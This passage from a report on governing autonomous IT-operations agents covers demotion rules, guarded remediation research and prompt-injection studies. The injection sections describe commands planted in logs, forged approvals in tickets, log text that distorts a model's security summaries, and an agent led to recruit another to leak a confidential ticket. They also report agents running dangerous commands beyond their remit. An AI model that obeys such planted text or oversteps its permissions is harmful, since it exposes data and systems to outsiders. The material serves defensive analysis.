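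The acceptable bound on the failure rate depends on how much harm a failure could do and how often the action runs. A 3% failure rate might be tolerable for a weekly restart when a second gateway carries the traffic, since it means about one or two failures a year. For 1,000 password resets a month, it means 30 failures a month, some of which could give an account to the wrong person. For rare actions, the company will never collect enough runs to establish a low bound, so it has to limit the harm through preconditions, a second gateway and automated risk checks.

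### Demotion

Moving an agent to a lower mode should require less evidence than moving it to a higher one, because a mistaken demotion only adds some approvals. Under Zheng and colleagues' framework, when operating conditions change, a company can go from A3 back to A2 without rating the system's capability again. A material change to the agent itself does call for a reassessment, as Infosecurity Magazine advises. Until that is complete, the agent can go back to proposing restarts instead of running them.

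A single failed restart after 100 successful ones raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3% to about 4.6%, so a company with a 3% limit should return restarts to review. Password resets can stay autonomous if the cause of the failure doesn't affect them. Repairs that engineers keep reversing also count against an agent, even if they never cause an outage. Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university change policy, lists frequent rollbacks among the indicators of poor change management.

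An expiry date prompts a review of the agent's pre-approval even when no incident has exposed a problem. In ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*, a co-founder of JumpCloud recommends that access should expire, because agents tend to keep temporary permissions from a pilot when they move into production. When the 90-day pre-approval for the VPN restart runs out, the agent should go back to asking for approval unless its owner has renewed the pre-approval.

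Changing the agent's operating mode doesn't change its permissions. That is appropriate if the agent restarted the right service at a bad moment, since a reviewer can judge the timing next time. If it got around a precondition or used a tool it shouldn't have, it might get around the approval prompt too, so the owner should also withdraw the restart permission until someone finds out how it happened.

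## Checks that decide whether a repair may run without a person

A restart may be the wrong repair even if the gateway agent has a current pre-approval to restart only the VPN service and the change window is open. If the service is stateless, meaning it keeps no data of its own between requests, a restart briefly interrupts users and makes them log in again. If it is stateful and is writing session records to disk, the restart may cut off a write and corrupt the records, and starting the service again won't fix them.

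A correct diagnosis doesn't remove this risk. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 39.5% to 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid repair. It also cites a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, while the best automated system repaired 17.9%.

Several research groups have built checks that evaluate each proposed repair against the current fault. Most test them on microservices, applications split into many small services that call one another.

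### Repair, measure, undo

The earliest of these designs lets the agent try a repair and reverses it if the system gets worse. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use separate agents for detection, diagnosis, repair and undoing. Only the last two may change the system, and never at the same time. Each attempt has three steps:

1. The repair agent records the system's state and its severity score.
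2. It runs up to 20 commands.
3. It measures the severity again. If the score has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

The severity score is

μ = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × broken service agreements + w₃ × unhealthy machines

with positive weights. In one example, a faulty upgrade raises the score from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the undo agent returns it to 15. If undoing always works, no attempt can leave the score higher than the original fault did. STRATUS refuses commands that it has no way to undo, and it converts some into safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

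This guarantee applies only before and after an attempt, so users still experience the period when the score is 30. Corrupted data also does not affect the score unless it triggers an alert or breaks a service.

With the model GPT-4o, STRATUS repaired 9 of 13 faults (69.2%) in AIOpsLab and 9 of 18 (50%) in ITBench, two collections of simulated cloud failures. The best rival agents repaired 46.2% and 9.2%. Much of STRATUS's success came from being able to undo its actions. On AIOpsLab, it repaired two faults with a single attempt, three when it could retry without undoing, and nine when it could do both. The headline results don't include a rate of harmful actions.

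The benchmark results also overstate how well STRATUS repairs real faults. In eight ITBench problems, it succeeded by restarting failed components one after another, which worked because a restart cleared the artificial fault. A restart wouldn't fix a wrong setting in a real configuration file.

Much of the same group later built a harder test with 90 problems, described in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026). The test hides the software that injects the faults and checks the live system instead of the alerts. Using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, STRATUS repaired 78.5% of the problems, the highest rate of any agent tested. When its diagnosis was wrong, it still repaired the fault in about 62% of runs, sometimes by applying a known remedy for a familiar symptom.

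### Trying the repair in a copy first

GuardedAct tries a repair on a simulated copy before anything touches the real system. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe the process:

1. The system collects a diagnosis, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements.
2. A language model ranks possible repairs of five types: restarting a service, draining its connections, shifting traffic, limiting request rates, or rolling back a configuration.
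3. A sandbox of simple stand-ins for the real services replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair, and simulates the next 60 seconds.
4. The software computes a blast-radius score from the simulated damage.
5. It combines that score with how easily people can reverse this type of repair. The result is the "rollback confidence", which decides whether the repair runs or goes to a person.

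The blast-radius score for a repair a is

B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

summed over the services within three steps of the target on the dependency map. Here w is a service's share of traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of the simulated minute in which the service runs much slower or returns many more errors. The confidence is

RC(a) = 1 − (B(a) / Bmax) × (1 − r(a))

where Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for this incident. The reversibility score r is 0.90 for a configuration rollback, 0.45 for rate limiting, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for a restart. The repair runs unattended if RC(a) ≥ θ, with θ set to 0.6 by default.

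Some invented cases show how the rule behaves:

| Repair | Its blast radius | Largest among the proposals | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.64 | Runs |
| Restart | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Goes to a person |
| Configuration rollback | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.90 | Runs |

The restart in the first row does ten times as much simulated damage as the one in the second, yet it runs because the model also proposed a more damaging action. Confidence also can never fall below r, so a configuration rollback always passes the default threshold, whatever the sandbox predicts. A company that adopts this formula should add an absolute limit on the blast radius.

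The reversibility score also depends on the type of repair and not on the service, so a restart gets 0.10 whether the service is stateless or stateful. The sandbox doesn't make up for this, because it measures delays, errors and traffic, and corrupted records may affect none of these within a minute.

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a mock social network with 30 running components. They injected five faults 100 times each: an overloaded processor, a slow downstream service, a memory leak, a wrong rate limit and an erratic network link.

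| Result | Language model alone | Fixed runbook | Model limited to the five repair types | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Previously unaffected services that the repair degraded | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Rollbacks that worked | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Repairs sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

More than half of the fall in damage comes from limiting the model to five kinds of repair. The sandbox and the threshold account for the rest and add about eight seconds to each repair. GuardedAct failed to restore the system in 12.6% of trials.

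Raising the threshold makes unattended repair safer and rarer:

| Threshold θ | Harm rate | Trials that recovered | Repairs sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 12% | 94% | 5% |
| 0.55 | Below 4% | 90% | 28% |
| 0.70 | Below 4% | 82% | 50% |
| 0.90 | Below 2% | 65% | 80% |

Since 65% of trials still recovered when 80% of repairs went to people, the recovery figure apparently includes faults that a person helped to repair. Cai and colleagues don't explain how they simulated that person. They also found that removing the threshold lowered recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points. This seems inconsistent with the table, where the best recovery came from a threshold of 0.30, which lets almost everything through. The direction of the trade-off is believable, but a company would have to find its own threshold.

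### A budget for wrong repairs

An alternative is to learn from records of past incidents which repairs tend to go wrong. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*. At each step their system can run a repair, call a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. It looks for the policy that will

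maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

where s is the situation, a is the decision, E is the expected value, and γ gives later steps less weight. The reward r is 1 for resolving the incident, 0 for a partial repair or a call to a person, and negative for a failure. The cost c counts wrong repairs, meaning those that fail or make matters worse, and the operator sets the budget ε.

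Before any repair runs, the software also estimates three risks: how far the effects could spread, how likely a rollback is to fail, and how much five separate predictors disagree about the outcome. It rules out the repair if any one of these exceeds its own limit. In GuardedAct's formula, by contrast, a small blast radius can make up for poor reversibility.

Dai and colleagues describe a network fault that cuts off a payment service. The standard runbook would restart the service, which could corrupt the state of payments in progress. The software rejects the restart because its irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeds the limit of 0.55. It drains the service's connections instead, and the incident ends in 52 seconds.

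The test bed was Train Ticket, a mock booking system with 41 services. The experimenters injected 11 types of fault, such as full processors, lost packets and killed components, and collected 8,320 decisions from 1,664 events. The "historical" decisions came from a simulated operator programmed to make some mistakes. On the events held back for testing, the system resolved 78.6% of incidents and had a wrong-repair rate of 11.2%. The corresponding figures were 76.1% and 18.3% for a runbook, and 72.4% and 21.4% for a language model without any risk check.

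Those two baselines never called a person, while the new system did so in 36.5% of decisions, and incidents that people then resolved count as successes. A fairer comparison has every method call a person in about 34% of decisions. The new system then had 11.4% wrong repairs and the best alternative had 13.8%, a much smaller improvement than the one over the two baselines.

| Budget ε | Wrong repairs | Incidents resolved | Decisions sent to a person |
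|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.8% | 80.3% | 48.2% |
| 0.10 | 11.2% | 78.6% | 36.5% |
| 0.20 | 16.2% | 76.8% | 18.4% |

With budgets of 5% and 10%, the measured rate exceeded the budget. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the budget isn't a formal guarantee, because it holds only if the records cover the situations the system later encounters. An operator who can tolerate a rate of 10% should therefore set the budget below 10% and measure the actual rate.

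How much runs unattended also depends on how busy the engineers are. The system called a person in 27.8% of decisions when the on-call load was 0.5 on a scale up to 1, and in 2.8% when the load was 0.8. This protects engineers from needless calls, and the three risk limits still apply. But engineers are often busiest during a major outage, when past incidents are a poor guide, so a company should ensure that a high load can't reduce calls about its most important systems.

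### Separating diagnosis from execution

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduces the chance that an agent acts before it has understood the fault by dividing the work among components with different permissions. The Observer plans the investigation but can't run any command. The Probe runs read-only commands. The Executor can change the system, but only with whitelisted commands, and it may request one more check before acting. A fourth component summarizes the raw output, and the Observer sees only this summary.

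AOI has no blast-radius score. It uses a whitelist to limit the kinds of command that can run, but relies on the language models to judge whether an allowed restart suits the current fault.

Yang and colleagues used all 86 AIOpsLab tasks, but only 13 of these ask for a repair. With the small model GPT-4o mini, AOI completed 7 of the 13, STRATUS 3 and the benchmark's own agent 1. Yang and colleagues credit the restrictions on AOI's Executor with preventing the premature repairs that corrupted the system under STRATUS, but they report no rate of harmful actions to support this, and AOI also differs from STRATUS in how it stores and condenses evidence. A stronger model mattered at least as much, since the benchmark's simple agent completed 10 of the 13 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

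AOI's headline success rate of 66.3% counts a task as solved if any of five runs solved it. The average for a single run was 38.6%. A company can't reset its live gateway and try again four times, so the single-run average is the relevant figure.

### Repairs on Azure's network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that repairs Microsoft's cloud network in production. One agent classifies the incident, another plans the repair, a third carries it out and a fourth verifies the result. Before each repair, the system checks which customers a failure would affect, whether enough spare equipment is running, and whether other work could add to the damage. If the predicted blast radius exceeds a limit, a person takes over. The system saves each device's configuration before changing it and restores it if the later checks fail. If the system fails too many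 times on one kind of incident, it automatically returns that kind to a lower operating mode.

According to Malik, the system resolves more than 90% of incidents of well-understood kinds without a person, in minutes instead of hours. It makes a needless repair in fewer than 5% of cases, and none of these has visibly affected customers.

Malik doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of devices, the dates, or the share of all incidents that belong to the well-understood kinds. These omissions matter most for the safety claim. By the formula for failure-free runs, if 300 needless repairs caused no visible harm, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be 1%. If there were only 30 such repairs, it would be about 10%. Malik also reports that "a small percentage" of repairs ended in a rollback, but gives no count.

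Even so, live deployments are rare. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) audited 22 systems built on language models and found only two that could change anything. Neither had a controlled comparison in production that measured both recovery and harm, their highest grade of evidence. Malik's paper doesn't have one either, since it compares the system with earlier human work without describing that baseline.

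### Faults in tests and faults in service

Most of these results come from tests with one artificial fault at a time. Clark and colleagues object to tests that use chaos-engineering tools, which act from outside the system to kill components or delay traffic. Such a tool creates a symptom with no defect behind it, so the only true repair is to switch the tool off. The payment-service study created all its faults with one of these tools, Chaos Mesh.

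Agents score much lower on unfamiliar faults. In *SREGym*, STRATUS repaired 83.3% of the problems from older test sets and 59.0% of those with new kinds of failure. When the experimenters added brief, unrelated disturbances, the rate for new kinds of failure fell to 30.8%. In one problem, a disk returned intermittent read errors. STRATUS and Claude Code both blamed the application in every run, and neither proposed examining the disk.

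Live systems also have several faults at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults into a running system over an hour, with around six active at a time. They based the mix of faults on a study of a large cloud service, in which faulty code and configuration caused 39.5% of serious incidents. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and the agents almost never completed a repair while the fault was still active. They deliberately made faults more frequent than in normal operations, so the score measures performance under stress and does not predict performance in ordinary conditions.

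Overlapping faults are a particular problem for undoing repairs. If a second fault begins while STRATUS is making a good repair, the severity score rises and the system reverses the repair. If an unrelated fault clears up during a bad repair, the score may fall, leaving the bad repair in place.

*Incident-Arena* comes closer to what an IT department needs to know. Its 20 tasks use complete applications under continuous traffic, and a repair must pass two checks. The first measures whether the service has recovered. The second restarts the service or triggers the fault again, and checks whether the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact. The best of ten agent configurations passed 64.3% of the time.

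### When the copy or the rollback fails

A simulated copy of a network can reveal only the dependencies somebody has recorded. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security teams, tests each proposed action in such a copy to catch mistakes such as isolating the only working DNS server, the machine that translates names into addresses. That works if the copy shows only one working server. If the company's payroll application uses the VPN gateway and nobody has entered this in the configuration database, a trial restart of the gateway will look harmless. A spare gateway running the real software is a better copy, but it has no employees connected, so it can't show what a restart does to live sessions.

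Cai and colleagues concede that their sandbox can't reproduce all the behaviour of a real system. It also doesn't test whether the diagnosis is correct. A repair aimed at the wrong service may do no damage in the sandbox and then run unattended on the real system, leaving the fault in place.

Rollbacks fail too, as one in ten did in GuardedAct's own test. Chen and colleagues admit that it is difficult to undo changes perfectly when an application holds its own data or has already contacted outside systems. Their lock keeps STRATUS's agents from changing the system at the same time, but it doesn't stop an engineer from correcting a setting by hand. If STRATUS then restores its earlier record of that setting, it overwrites the correction.

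A rollback is itself a series of tool calls, and any of them can go wrong halfway. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a change takes effect but the confirmation never arrives. It used two small open models and 2,880 pairs of trials, with the fault present in one trial of each pair. The agents completed 83.5% of the tasks without the fault. When the confirmation was missing, they recovered correctly in 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that repeated the call made the same change twice in 53.3% of trials.

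The remedy is to give each request a unique key, so that the receiving system can detect a repeat and ignore it. Every recovery succeeded on the three test services that supported such keys, but the key made no difference on most of the others. Before a company relies on automatic rollback, it should therefore check that the gateway detects repeated requests, and rehearse a rollback in which the first reply is lost.

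### What no rollback restores

Some actions leave effects outside the system that made them:

| Action | What the company can restore | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Posting the login server's log in a ticket that a supplier can read | The ticket, by deleting the comment | Whatever the supplier has read or received by email |
| Telling all staff that the VPN will be down | Accurate information, by sending a correction | Whatever people did because of the first message |
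| Resetting a password for an impostor | The owner's access | Whatever the impostor read or copied |
| Wiping a disk that has no backup | An empty disk | The loss of the data |

Software that cleans up after an agent has the same limit. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives an example rule for an agent that has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. Under this rule, the agent deletes the copy and checks that no others remain. This prevents further exposure but does not reverse it if someone has already opened the file.

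A blast-radius score based on delays and errors can make a harmful disclosure look safe. Posting a log in a ticket causes no delays or errors, so its score would be zero and GuardedAct's formula would give it the maximum confidence of 1. GuardedAct avoids this problem because none of its five repair types sends information anywhere. A company that applies the formula to a service desk agent, which writes to people all day, needs a separate rule for disclosures.

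*SENTINEL-RL* has such a rule for permanent actions. It lets only reversible actions run unattended, attaches a reversal script to each, and requires a person to authorise wiping data or destroying a credential. Applied strictly, the rule would also forbid an unattended gateway restart, because a dropped call can't be restored. The company can reasonably exempt the restart because it knows beforehand roughly how many people will lose their connections and for how long, but it has no such estimate for a leaked log.

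## What happens when an outsider steers the agent

An outsider can misuse an agent's permissions by writing something the agent will read. This is easy on a service desk, where the gateway agent reads tickets before it chooses a tool. Anyone who can file a ticket can reach the agent this way, and so can anyone who can email the desk if the company turns emails into tickets.

Even more people can write to logs. When someone types a wrong username on the VPN login page, the login server usually records what they typed. Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, points out that applications commonly copy a user's input into the error message it caused, so an attacker can write to a company's cloud logs without any access to its cloud. Security logs are more exposed still, because they exist to record what attackers do. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, observe that a single web request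 can carry both an attempted break-in and a message to the model that later reads the log.

The company can't simply withhold this text, because the agent needs it to diagnose anything.

### The confused deputy

Suppose a ticket contains a sentence telling the agent to restart the gateway, and the agent obeys. The gateway accepts the call because it can't distinguish a restart based on a diagnosis from one prompted by the ticket. The agent is a confused deputy, meaning it has used its authority on behalf of someone who isn't allowed to restart the gateway. The permission rules have worked as written, because they allow the agent to restart the gateway and only stop the ticket's author from doing so directly.

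Delegated authority doesn't solve the problem because it checks the agent's permissions against those of the person who started the agent, often an administrator, regardless of who wrote the text the agent reads. A stricter rule would limit the agent to actions that every author of that text could take. But the agent could then never restart the gateway for a VPN ticket, because the employee who reported the fault has no right to do so.

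Confused deputy attacks also happen without a language model. In November 2026 the security firm Varonis reported that ServiceNow users with certain junior roles could put code in a ticket template, and the code ran in the session of whoever applied the template. If that person was an administrator, the attacker could take over the administrator's session. According to HeadTopics' *Varonis報告：ServiceNow AI Platformの深刻なセッション乗っ取り脆弱性*, ServiceNow has fixed a related flaw but regards the templates' underlying behaviour as intended. An attacker may be able to steer an agent with ordinary sentences instead of code.

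### Commands planted in cloud logs

Shah tested eight models as debugging assistants on Amazon's cloud. He planted 32 malicious commands in logs, error reports and build output, usually presenting them as the recommended repair, and added 10 harmless records as controls. Each model could read these records and issue any command, but the test software intercepted the commands so that none took effect. Shah ran each attack five times on each model, for a total of 160 attack runs per model.

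The first column of figures shows how often a model ran the exact planted command, and the second shows how often it ran any dangerous command. The third gives results when the model was instructed to report its findings and not to carry out repairs. The last gives results for the harmless records.

| Model | Planted command | Any dangerous command | Planted command, told not to repair | Dangerous command on harmless records |
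|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

Noticing an attack didn't reliably protect a model. Claude Sonnet flagged the planted text in 71.9% of runs and never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4%. It ran no dangerous commands on the harmless records, so the planted text probably influenced it. The attack's effect on Claude Opus is harder to judge because that model ran dangerous commands about as often without an attack. In one case Gemini recognised a command as suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to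 the attacker, and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

Planted instructions worked better when they looked plausible. In five runs of each attack, GPT-4o resisted an obvious one every time and obeyed one that cited an invented company procedure every time. Six of the planted commands would have run the attacker's own program. Six of the eight models ran at least one of these commands, and the two Claude models ran none.

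Commercial prompt-injection filters gave almost no protection here. Microsoft's caught one attack in 32 and Google's caught none, while Amazon's doesn't inspect what tools return. The filters detected the same text once Shah removed it from its log format, so the surrounding timestamps and service names had hidden it. Checking the commands the model proposed worked somewhat better, because dangerous commands have recognisable patterns whatever prompted them.

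The instruction not to repair anything was a strong defence for most models, but Llama still ran the planted command in 30% of runs. An agent without a tool for running commands could not have run it. Shah notes that real agents often have narrower tools than his test agents, so the figures are an upper bound on the damage. He wrote the attacks by hand, and several of the models were old when he tested them in April 2026.

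### Fake approvals in network tickets

Removing every powerful tool also stops the agent from making legitimate changes. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off with 130 invented network problems. Forty contained no attack, 40 contained an obvious one, and 40 contained a more plausible one, such as a false claim that a manager had approved the change. The other ten required a configuration change that people had actually approved.

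For each problem, three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) each chose one call to one of six simulated tools. A call counted as unsafe if it changed a configuration without approval or exposed a sensitive map of the network.

| Defence | Unsafe calls, obvious attacks | Unsafe calls, plausible attacks | Approved changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
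| Safety instructions | 13.4% | 37.8% | 100% |
| Instructions plus a reminder after the ticket text | 10.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Block on the configuration tool | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Check against the approval record | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Defences that relied on wording worked much better on some models than on others. With safety instructions, attacks still succeeded in 63.75% of runs on Qwen but 3.75% on Llama, so a company that switches models can't assume its old instructions will still work.

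Blocking the configuration tool stopped every legitimate change. It also let through the attack in all 12 runs that targeted the network map, because reading the map requires a different tool.

The last defence ignores any claim of approval in the ticket. Before a configuration change, ordinary software looks up the change request and checks that the tool, device and patch match what people approved and that the maintenance window is open. If any check fails, the software substitutes a safe action, such as fetching logs. None of the 240 attacks led to an unsafe action, which follows from the design, since no attack came with a genuine approval. The more informative result is that the agent still took a useful action in 99.2% of the attacked cases.

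The check was the best defence in the test, but it assumes that an outsider can't alter the approval record. If the agent can approve changes, a planted sentence could lead it to create an approval and then use it, which would defeat the check.

### An agent that only advises

An agent in the read-and-advise mode can't carry out a planted command, but it can still mislead the person who reads its advice. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with GPT-4o mini, which had no tools and assisted analysts in a security operations centre, the team that watches a company's systems for attacks. The model had to label log entries as harmless or malicious, summarise them, or recommend a response. Each test used 200 invented entries, of which 120 were malicious and contained planted text.

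Planted text that directly told the model to ignore its instructions never changed a label. When the text falsely claimed to come from a security administrator, the model labelled 68% of the malicious entries harmless. Marking the fields as untrusted reduced that to 15%. Also limiting the model to a fixed set of answers raised it to 33%, perhaps because this restricts what the model can write without changing what it has read.

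Summaries were the weakest point. Text that imitated the end of the log, followed by an official verdict, distorted 96% of them. Most of the distorted summaries left out the attack or played it down, and few explicitly called the entry harmless, so a monitor that looked only for false labels would have missed nearly all of them. With fixed summary templates, the same text still distorted 38% of summaries. Without defences, it altered 39% of recommendations, and each of those advised an analyst to do nothing about a real attack.

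The results cover one small model from 2024 and artificial logs, so the percentages may not carry over to newer models. Such figures can date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulator from earlier research, which predicted that direct commands would succeed in 92% of cases, but with the real model they succeeded in 0%.

On the VPN ticket, an intruder guessing passwords could type a message to the agent into the username field. If the agent summarises the log as routine login errors, the engineer may restart the service and close the ticket while the guessing continues. Limits on the agent's tools don't apply to that decision, because she makes it under her own authority. Linking each claim in the summary to the log lines behind it would at least let her check it.

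### One ServiceNow agent recruits another

In November 2025 AppOmni, which sells security software for business applications, showed how planted text could affect agents other than the one that reads it. When one of ServiceNow's agents can't finish a task alone, it can find and call others. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel join the same team and are visible to each other. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello found that many administrators didn't know this.

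Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One categorised incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. He then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. As that user, he filed a ticket containing planted instructions.

When the administrator asked the first agent to handle the ticket, it recruited the second. The second agent read a confidential ticket and copied its contents into the one the low-privileged user had filed, where that user could read them. By default, both agents worked with the privileges of the administrator who had started the session. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, planted text led agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outsider.

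ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended and revised its documentation to explain it. Its reply is partly defensible, because customers could already change every setting involved. But the defaults created the risky combination, and few customers review settings they don't know about.

### An impersonator with an agent at hand

Costello's second finding began with an ordinary security flaw. ServiceNow lets outside chat programs, such as Slack, pass messages to its chatbot. The connections that came with its AI agents all used one fixed secret, the same for every customer. According to AppOmni, anyone with the secret could pose as any employee by giving that person's email address, without a password or second login step.

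On its own, this would have had a limited effect, because an impostor could send messages in someone else's name but couldn't see the replies. The agents made it much worse, because an impostor could use the same route to start any active agent that the impersonated person was allowed to use, even one the company had never deployed to a chat channel. One agent that ServiceNow supplied to all customers had a tool for creating records in any table, including the tables of users and their roles. Costello used it to create an account for himself with full administrator rights.

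The tool was in supervised mode, so the agent stopped and asked for confirmation before each step. This safeguard works only if the person confirming is who they appear to be. Costello couldn't see the address the request went to, but he knew roughly when it would come and sent a message telling the agent to proceed.

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the agent. On 30 October it updated "the majority of hosted instances" (customers' copies of the platform that ServiceNow runs itself), according to its advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*. Customers who run their own copies had to install the update. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January. ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and knew of no attacks that had used it.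 The GCVE vulnerability database classes it as execution with unnecessary privileges, a failure of least privilege.

### When the platform itself fails

ServiceNow enforces its roles, record rules, masks and operating modes in its own software, so a flaw in that software can disable all of them at once. On 27 August 2026 the company disclosed four such flaws. An attacker could exploit each of them "in certain circumstances" without logging in:

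| Flaw | What an attacker could do | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-18885 | Run code on the platform, and read or change data | 10 |
| CVE-2026-18886 | Create or change data and gain higher privileges | 10 |
| CVE-2026-74820 | Send commands directly to the customer's database | 10 |
| CVE-2026-6876 | Escape the sandbox that confines scripts, and run code | High |

ServiceNow wrote the official descriptions of the flaws, including the one in MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation via System Configuration Image Upload Processor* (2026). The company said it had updated the instances it hosts, had given the update to customers who run their own, and knew of no exploitation. Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform* adds that ServiceNow found the flaws through its own research and its disclosure programme.

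An attacker who could exploit one of these flaws could read the tickets directly, so they would have little need to trick an agent. But an agent could extend the damage to other systems. Approvals and change windows are also records on the platform, and an attacker who could rewrite them might mark a harmful change to the VPN gateway as approved. The check that performed best in *NetInjectBench* would then let the agent make that change.

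ServiceNow also had security problems before and after August. In June, attackers used another flaw to query customers' tables without logging in, according to TechRadar's *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data*. The Hacker News' *Critical ServiceNow AI Platform Flaw Exploited for Unauthenticated Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that attackers were exploiting in July, according to a security firm. The flaw's discoverers said it exposed a customer's whole instance and every proxy server connected to it. ServiceNow found no evidence that those attacks involved instances it hosts. In September, it disclosed five more flaws, two of them rated 9.3 for severity, according to Security NEXT's *「ServiceNow AI Platform」にSQLiなど複数脆弱性* (2026).

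Because of these flaws, a system other than ServiceNow should enforce at least one limit on every dangerous action. If the gateway refuses everything from the agent's account except a restart of the VPN service, a forged approval in ServiceNow can't make it accept a patch. The flaws don't show that ServiceNow is less secure than its competitors, since a company that looks for flaws and publishes them will have more on record.

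### Which limits would have worked

| Attack | Would have prevented it | Would only have reduced the harm | Would have done nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in logs | Tools and an account that can only read | Human approval of each command, or an instruction not to repair | A short-lived token, because the agent acts while it is valid |
| Fake approval in a ticket | A check against the real approval record | Blocking the configuration tool, which leaves the network map exposed | A list of who may start the agent |
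| Misleading summary | Nothing short of withholding the attacker's text | Marking untrusted fields, and showing the original log lines | Limits on tools and timing |
| One agent recruiting another | Putting the two agents in separate teams | Supervised mode and role masking | The low-privileged user's own read restrictions |
| Impersonation | A second login step when linking accounts | A tool that can't write to the user and role tables | Supervised mode as configured |
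| Platform flaws | Installing the update before an attack | Limits enforced by other systems | Roles, masks and modes on the platform |

Human approval has a different value in the two AppOmni cases. In the first, an approval request would have shown the real administrator that a request to categorise one ticket had led to an attempt to copy another. AppOmni recommends supervised mode for this reason, though the administrator would still have had to notice the mismatch. Customers also need to check a system setting, off by default, that makes all of an agent's tools autonomous if any one of them is. In the second case, the attacker gave the approval, whereas a confirmation sent to the administrator's phone would have reached the right person.

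Role masking could have stopped the agents from creating new administrators in both cases. It might not have protected the confidential ticket, because an agent that handles tickets needs a role that can read them. ServiceNow began to require role masking only after it learned of both problems.

Lists of who may start an agent failed against every attack. In most of these attacks, a trusted employee starts the agent, so the list allows it. The impostor passed the check by posing as a trusted employee.

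A company can test the limits it sets on an agent by assuming that an outsider makes every decision for the agent. With the gateway agent, the outsider could trigger only restarts that the company has pre-approved. But the outsider could have the agent copy usernames from the gateway's log into a ticket, where the outsider could read them unless placeholders had replaced them. The company could also restrict the agent to writing internal notes and have a person send the replies, but employees would wait longer for an answer.
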